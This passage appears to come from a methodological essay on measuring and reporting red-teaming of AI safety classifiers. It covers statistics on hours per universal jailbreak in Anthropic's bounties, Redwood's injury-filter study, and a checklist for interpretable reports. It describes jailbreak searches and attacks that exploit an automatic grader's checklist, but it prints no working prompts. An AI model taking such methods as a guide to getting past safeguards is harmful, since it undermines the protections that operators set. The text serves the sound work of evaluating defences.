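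Assuming a constant rate hides differences in skill. Suppose five of the 183 participants could each find a universal jailbreak in 100 hours on average, and the others never could. If everyone worked equally long, the five would spend about 82 of the 3,000 hours searching and would have a 44% chance of finding nothing. The true rate for the whole group would be one jailbreak per 3,660 hours, well within the limit, even though one of the five could break the system in a few weeks of full-time work.

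Something similar happened with the two-stage system. The bounty programme produced no attack that got the system to answer all eight questions in as much detail as an unguarded model would. But Cunningham and colleagues say in a footnote that experts outside the programme found universal jailbreaks, using automated tools and substantial effort.

Another problem is that attackers learn as they work, so 183 people working for 16 hours each may achieve less than a few people working for months. In the later exercises, four attacks got the last-generation system to answer every question, and the attackers reported spending an average of 27 hours on each. The one attack that did the same against the exchange classifier took 100 hours. Many of the prototype's attackers may have stopped before spending as long as these later attacks took.

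The public test also gives evidence against a constant rate. All four full passes came on the last two of the seven days. If passes had been equally likely on each day, the chance of this would have been (2/7)⁴, or less than 1%. Participants may have needed several days to work through the levels, learned from one another, or worked longer hours after Anthropic announced cash prizes on the third day.

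When red-teamers all start with the same well-known methods, they duplicate much of each other's work. If each of the 183 participants spent ten hours trying the same published attacks, 1,830 of the 3,000 hours would amount to only ten hours of distinct search. The total would then be about 1,180 distinct hours, and the limit would rise to about one per 390 hours.

Participants may not have spent all of the recorded hours searching. Someone who sent one query and then left would count as active until the end of the interval. Others may have used their free access for unrelated work, so Cunningham and colleagues excluded the queries of anyone whose refusal rate was 5% or less. If a third of the 3,000 hours were idle, the limit would be one per 670 hours. High-volume scripts seem to have mattered less, since excluding probable automated traffic changed the estimate by less than 150 hours.

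The size of the reward also limits how much robustness a bounty can demonstrate. If a universal jailbreak takes 1,000 hours to find, a $15,000 prize pays $15 an hour, and a skilled attacker can earn more elsewhere. People may stop searching because the pay is too low, well before they run out of ideas. Sharma and colleagues also note that participants could claim the reward with answers half as detailed as the unguarded model's, so they had little reason to make a successful attack stronger.

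Counting people instead of hours avoids several of these assumptions. None of the 183 active participants succeeded, so by the rule of three, the 95% upper confidence limit on a similar person's chance of success with the same time and rewards is about 1.6%. This limit still holds if skill varies, people learn or some recorded time was idle, provided that future attackers come from the same population and work independently. At that limit, about 16 of 1,000 attackers would be expected to succeed, and any one of them could publish a working method.

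### First breaks, total breaks and questions answered

The time to a first break depends on what counts as a break. The Decoder (2025) reported on 9 February that someone had passed all eight levels of Anthropic's public test after about 3,700 collective hours, but that nobody had yet found a universal jailbreak. Anthropic later confirmed that one participant had found a universal jailbreak, and gave the same rounded total of 3,700 hours for the whole test. Neither account shows how many hours participants had spent before that jailbreak was found.

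The time to the first or fastest break is also a poor basis for comparing systems. Cunningham and colleagues note that the fastest high-risk find against the production system took 30 hours, longer than the fastest against any other system. But there was only one such find against the production system, and there were 13 against the last-generation system. If finds took 30 hours on average against both systems and the chance of success were constant over time, the fastest of 13 would take about 2.3 hours on average.

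The number of breaks found depends on how much people search and how they are rewarded. Anthropic initially offered prizes only to the first person to pass all levels of its public test and the first to do so with a universal jailbreak. Anyone who found a second method had less reason to submit it. A tester who wants to know how many distinct weaknesses exist should pay for each one and check whether any two reports describe the same flaw.

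Red-teamers can obtain many answers from a system without finding a universal jailbreak. The software developer Simon Willison (2025) was disappointed that Anthropic had set a single universal jailbreak as the goal, because an attack that worked on only some of the questions would still reveal concerning gaps. Participants testing the prototype, for example, collectively obtained answers to all ten questions at the half-detail standard. Four reports contained passing answers to the hardest question, and more than 30 contained passing answers to the easiest.

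When Sharma and colleagues combined each participant's reports, they found that the best participant had gotten answers to six of the ten questions in as much detail as the unguarded model gave. If a process required ten such answers and an attacker had an independent 60% chance of getting each, the chance of getting all ten would be only 0.6%. The team uses a similar calculation, which they caution is only illustrative, to argue that partial protection can greatly reduce the danger. But real attackers can keep trying, share answers or find the missing information elsewhere.

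The number of questions answered also depends on the grader. Sharma and colleagues found that the most successful reports mainly exploited the checklist. Their answers contained many of the expected terms but were less useful than the unguarded model's. In the public test, Anthropic found that a corrected version of its automatic grader would have changed the outcome of 0.26% of submissions. Even that few errors could matter when only four people pass every level.

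### Reports on newer models

More recent announcements report several of these outcomes, often without the hours needed to interpret them. According to Puresource News, a bug bounty on the classifiers guarding Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, ran for over 1,000 hours without a universal jailbreak. If that secondhand figure is right, the rule of three gives an upper limit of about one universal jailbreak per 330 hours. This limit is weaker than the one for the 2025 prototype because the search was shorter.

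For Claude Fable 5.1, released in September 2026, Anthropic reported no evidence of a "critical severity jailbreak". A critical severity jailbreak is a different outcome from a universal jailbreak, so this result can't be compared with the earlier counts. Anthropic also said it had chosen a wide safety margin and that the classifiers would continue to block some harmless or borderline requests.

AISI's experts found a universal jailbreak of the safeguards against computer intrusion on OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that the jailbreak produced forbidden content for every malicious query OpenAI had supplied. This result shows how much the jailbreak could unlock, but not how much work it took to find.

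OpenAI's *Path to Astra* instead reports the share of requests refused. On its jailbreak tests for computer intrusion, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The share not refused therefore fell from 41% to 8.5%, by a factor of nearly five. An attacker wouldn't necessarily need five times as long to find a method that works, because attackers can build on whichever attempts get through.

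## What a report must contain to be interpretable

Readers can interpret a speedup, or a search that found nothing, only if the report explains how people searched. Those details are easy to record during an experiment but hard to reconstruct afterwards. The table lists them in roughly the order a team would settle or record them.

| What to report | What readers may wrongly conclude without it |
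|---|---|
| The classifier's version and threshold | A result for a strict prototype applies to the version people use |
| The share of harmless texts it rejects, or the loss of quality | The filter has become better at spotting harm, when it only rejects more of everything |
| The written definition of success, and how often labellers agreed | The classifier has become weaker, when the definition has become looser |
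| The searchers' number, skill, training and pay | The filter resists experts, when beginners tested it for an hour each |
| Access, tools and instructions in every arm | A menu of suggestions saved time, when the starting texts did |
| How people came to be in each arm | The tool made people faster, when faster people chose the tool |
| Total search time, and how the team recorded it | A system with one known break is safer than a system with ten, when people barely searched the first |
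| Submissions, validated failures and unfinished searches in each arm | The tool has no effect, when the slower arm's failed searches are missing |
| Results for each person | The tool helps most people, when one person accounts for the gain |
| The severity of the failures | Two filters are equally safe, when one lets through vague hints and the other explicit killings |
| The source of the texts, and the denominator of every rate | Ordinary readers will see failures as often as attackers produce them |
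| Confidence intervals, and what the team resampled | New searchers would get a similar result, when the interval covers only more attempts by the same people |
| Changes to the classifier, tool or rules during the test | The pooled result describes the current version |
| Examples of failures, and the logs | The calculations are correct, when nobody outside the team can check them |

Changes made during a test are easy to leave out of a report, because developers naturally want to fix what searchers find. Suppose searchers find nine failures in 50 hours, the developer patches the filter, and they find one more in the next 50 hours. Reporting "ten failures in 100 hours" would describe neither version. Searchers needed about 5.6 hours per failure with the old filter and 50 with the patched one, but because the second figure is based on a single failure, its 95% interval runs from about 9 hours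 to about 2,000.

The tool can also change if it relies on a language model that the supplier updates. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends fixing the model version for the whole experiment. It also gives a reason to release data and logs. One review found significant coding errors in about a quarter of its articles, even in fields that require authors to share data and code.

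### How existing proposals differ

*Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) compared public accounts of six red-teaming exercises on language models. Only three accounts included specific examples of harmful behaviour, and none gave the full cost. The paper proposed that every report should state at least the resources used, whether the exercise met goals set in advance, what the developer did about the findings, and what other tests the system had undergone. It also included a longer set of questions to ask before, during and after an exercise.

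These questions are broader than the list above. They include why the team chose to look for one vulnerability rather than another, how diverse the team is, and who is responsible for each fix. A developer needs those answers to decide how to respond to a failure, but a reader can interpret a speedup without them. But the questions don't cover agreement between labellers, results per person or confidence intervals, which a reader needs to tell a real speedup from chance.

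Feffer and colleagues also read the comments that companies, academics and others sent to the US National Institute of Standards and Technology about red-teaming. Even companies with red-teaming experience wanted concrete guidance.

*On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) examines one item from the earlier set, the instructions that participants receive. The researchers reviewed 228 exercises and methods and identified 13 ways in which instructions vary. They then rewrote five real sets of instructions to name different harms at three levels of detail, and gave all 45 versions to the same automated attacker. In 22,500 attacks on five language models, the vaguest and the most specific descriptions of the harm produced more successes than those in between. Including examples in the instructions was associated with more successes, and defining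 the harm with fewer. The researchers conclude that readers cannot interpret the results of an exercise without its instructions.

The evidence about examples and definitions is weaker than the evidence about detail. The researchers varied the level of detail themselves, but the examples and definitions came with the five original sets of instructions, which also differed in other ways. The attackers were also language models, and people may respond differently. Still, printing the instructions takes little effort, and small differences in wording could matter. For example, Redwood's rewriting page told contractors to lower the score "while keeping it violent", although illnesses also met the written definition of injury. That wording may have led some contractors to avoid illnesses.

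Of these proposals, *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed on human baselines. It sets a standard for AI developers' reports on dangerous capabilities, with 28 criteria that a reader can each grade as satisfied, partly satisfied or not satisfied. The standard covers chemistry and biology benchmarks (fixed sets of test questions), and McCaslin and colleagues warn that meeting it would not be enough for a report on red-teaming.

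Their criteria for human baselines also apply well here, because people searching without a tool are the baseline for measuring it. A report should describe who these people were, how the team recruited them, how well they performed, how their test differed from the AI's, and how the team elicited their performance. If there was no human baseline, the report should explain why and offer another comparison.

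The standard also counts only what appears in the report itself. That rule would have helped readers of the injury study, because Ziegler published his doubts about the doubling of search time in a separate blog post. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) applied the standard to three companies' reports from spring 2025. All three included some of the recommended details, but many details appeared inconsistently and a few were missing from all three.

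*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* most closely fits the comparison of assisted and unassisted searchers. Its 33 guidelines are for experiments that randomly assign access to an AI system, and it warns about problems such as people in the control group secretly using a chatbot. For new causal claims, it sets a significance level of 0.005 instead of the usual 0.05, so a speedup would need a 99.5% confidence interval that excludes 1.

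Redwood's tool would pass this test against the baseline classifier but not the retrained one. With standard errors roughly estimated from the published times, the 99.5% intervals for the speedup are 1.1 to 2.1 and 0.96 to 3.0, respectively. At this stricter level, detecting a speedup of 1.5 with 80% power would take about 160 finds in each arm instead of 95. The extra searching seems excessive for a team deciding whether to keep a menu on its own web page, but more reasonable for a published claim that other people will rely on.

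Two of the proposals also ask for a record of what the team decided in advance, which the list above lacks. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a general proposal for reporting AI evaluations, calls for a plan before the test is used. McCaslin and colleagues ask developers to state which results would have disproved their conclusions, and whether they registered this beforehand. A team measuring a speedup should also publish a dated plan, because the speedup can depend heavily on how the team counts unfinished searches. The plan lets readers see that the team did not choose its method after looking at the results. For tests of language models, the plan can also record whether complying with each request would meet the definition of success, a check that Chouldechova and colleagues recommend.

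### What can stay private

Developers have good reasons not to publish everything. A detailed account of an attack may help someone repeat it, and a table of individual results may embarrass the people in it. Sharma and colleagues left out some details of their classifiers for security. Ziegler and colleagues were able to release much more, including their adversarial texts, classifiers and story generator, because getting an injury into a machine-written story does little harm.

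But most of the items on the list, such as how many people tested the filter, how long they searched and what they earned, would not help an attacker. Feffer and colleagues consider costs relatively safe to publish and useful to outside groups planning their own tests. Search times can be an exception when they are broken down by category. If a report shows that one category of forbidden request took ten minutes to unlock and the others took days, attackers will know where to start. The developer could hold back the breakdown until it has fixed the weakness.

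For the sensitive items, a team can publish a summary and show the details to an auditor:

| Detail | Public summary | Shown to an auditor |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | Share of harmless texts rejected | Exact value, and when the team set it |
| Successful attacks | Number of each type and severity, with a redacted example | Full texts |
| Instructions | Length, level of detail, and whether they include examples and definitions | Full wording |
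| Results per person | Range of individual speedups | Each person's hours and finds, under a code name |
| Logs | Totals for each arm | The records behind the totals |

Code names alone don't keep people anonymous in a group of 12, because colleagues may recognise whoever found twice as many failures as anyone else. Publishing each person's speedup reveals less about them than publishing their speed, since a slow searcher and a fast one can both have a speedup of 1.5.

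McCaslin and colleagues suggest giving sensitive details to an independent party, such as a government AI institute, and including a statement from it in the report. The statement should specify what the auditor checked, because readers learn very little from "reviewed the results". For example, if the auditor recalculated the speedup from the logs and agreed with the labels on 50 randomly chosen successes, readers know that the arithmetic is right and, by the rule of three, that probably no more than about 6% of the successes are mislabelled.

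An attack on one company's model may also work on another's. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) recommends that testers report flaws on a standard form and that a coordinating centre pass the reports to everyone affected, as is done in computer security. It also recommends safe harbour protection for testers who act in good faith. These arrangements would help developers fix flaws, but the public would still need a summary to interpret the results.

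### Two papers measured against the list

The next table applies the list to the injury paper and to the 2025 paper on Anthropic's prototype classifiers. Like the standard by McCaslin and colleagues, it assesses only what each document reports, not the quality of the experiment. The result to interpret in the injury paper is how long people took with and without the tool, and in the classifier paper it is that the search found no universal jailbreak.

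| Item | Ziegler and colleagues | Sharma and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Version and threshold | Reported (Section 5.1, Appendix A.3) | Partly: the underlying model but not the thresholds (Section 4.1) |
| False positives or quality | Reported (Sections 5.1 and 5.4) | Reported (Section 4.1) |
| Success definition and label agreement | Partly: full definition (Appendix A.1.2), but a count of disagreements that doesn't fit the size of the test set (Appendix A.1.6) | Partly: rule and grading method (Section 4.1, Appendix G), but no error rates where the paper discusses the grader's mistakes (Section 4.2) |
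| Searchers | Missing for the timed tests; hourly pay unavailable (Checklist, item 5c) | Partly: numbers and pay (Section 4.1), but experience only for everyone invited, not for active participants (Appendix H.2) |
| Access, tools and instructions | Partly: described for assisted searchers (Section 4.4.3, Appendix A.4.1), unclear for unassisted ones (Section 5.2) | Partly: access and feedback (Section 4.1), but not how many people used other language models to help them (Section 4.2) |
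| Assignment | Partly: described for the classifiers (Appendix A.4.1), but not for the tool (Section 5.2) | Not applicable, because there was only one arm |
| Total time and recording | Partly: clock rules (Appendix A.4.1), but no total hours | Reported (Section 4.1, Appendix H.4) |
| Submissions, validated failures, unfinished searches | Partly: number of assisted texts and share confirmed (Section 4), but no unassisted counts or skipped texts | Reported (Section 4.2, Appendix H.3) |
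| Results per person | Missing | Partly: each participant's best result (Section 4.2), but not their hours |
| Severity | Partly: assisted texts only (Section 5.3) | Reported, at two levels of detail (Section 4.2) |
| Source of texts and denominator | Reported (Appendices A.1.4 and A.4.2) | Partly: ten questions and Claude.ai traffic, but no sample size for the 44% refusal rate (Section 4.1) |
| Intervals and resampling unit | Partly: intervals for all four times, but no resampling unit for the unassisted ones (Section 5.2) | Partly: interval for hours, resampling survey respondents (Appendix H.4), but none for the rate of jailbreaks (Section 4.2) |
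| Changes during the test | Reported: updates during training rounds (Section 4.4), then fixed final classifiers (Section 5.3) | Partly: a change in the rule on retries (Section 4.1) and a software fault (Section 4.2), without dates |
| Examples and logs | Partly: all adversarial texts (Appendix A.1.7) and the log of one attack (Appendix C.5), but no mention of releasing timing logs | Partly: two submitted answers (Appendix H.5) |

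If each reported item earns one point and each partly reported item earns half a point, the injury paper scores 8 out of 14 and the other paper 8.5 out of 13. The totals are a poor guide to which result is easier to interpret, because some gaps matter more than others. In the injury paper, Ziegler and colleagues are unusually open about their classifiers, data and mistakes. For example, they disclose that a bug put 15 rewritten validation texts into the training set, and explain why this did not affect the results. The paper's gaps are mostly in the short section that compares searches with and without the tool, so they affect the speedup most. A table with the number of people, hours, submissions, validated failures and skipped texts in each of the four conditions would have filled most of them.

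Sharma and colleagues give much more information about people and time. They also explain why they excluded 28 of the 113 submitted reports from their analysis: 17 were not applicable, nine attacked the wrong subject and two had been replaced by later versions. A reader can therefore calculate that the nine reports with passing answers to more than six questions were 8% of those submitted, or 11% of the 85 analysed.

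Omitting the hours per person is more serious, because readers can't tell whether most participants searched for a couple of days or a few searched for weeks while the rest soon gave up.

### A model results paragraph

In this example, a team tested whether highlighting and a menu of replacements help people break a story filter. All the numbers are invented.

> Twelve contractors with experience in creative writing attacked version 3.1 of the filter at a threshold of 0.002, where it rejects 24% of randomly chosen harmless continuations (2,400 of 10,000). After four hours of practice on a different filter, each contractor searched for eight hours with the tool and eight without it, in a balanced, randomly assigned order. In both arms, contractors saw a live score and started from randomly chosen injurious continuations. Only the assisted arm had the highlighting and the menu. The team banned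 chatbots in both arms and checked screen recordings. Contractors earned $30 an hour, with equal prizes in each arm. The web page timed all work, including work on abandoned texts, but excluded breaks. In 96 hours per arm, contractors submitted 160 texts and abandoned 61 without the tool, and submitted 270 and abandoned 38 with it. Labellers who did not know which arm a text came from confirmed 144 of the unassisted submissions and 216 of the assisted ones under the published definition. The first two labellers disagreed on 39 of the 430 texts (kappa 0.67). The time per validated failure was 40 minutes without the tool and 27 with it, a speedup of 1.5 (95% interval 1.1 to 2.0, resampling contractors). Individual speedups ranged from 0.7 to 3.1. Two raters judged 18 of the unassisted failures and 24 of the assisted ones to be severe, too few to show whether the tool helped people find severe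 failures. The filter, tool and rules did not change during the test. The instructions and validated texts are public, and an independent auditor recalculated the speedup from the timing logs.

These results would justify the claim that contractors like these find validated failures in version 3.1 of the filter about 1.5 times as fast with the highlighting and menu as without them (95% interval 1.1 to 2.0).
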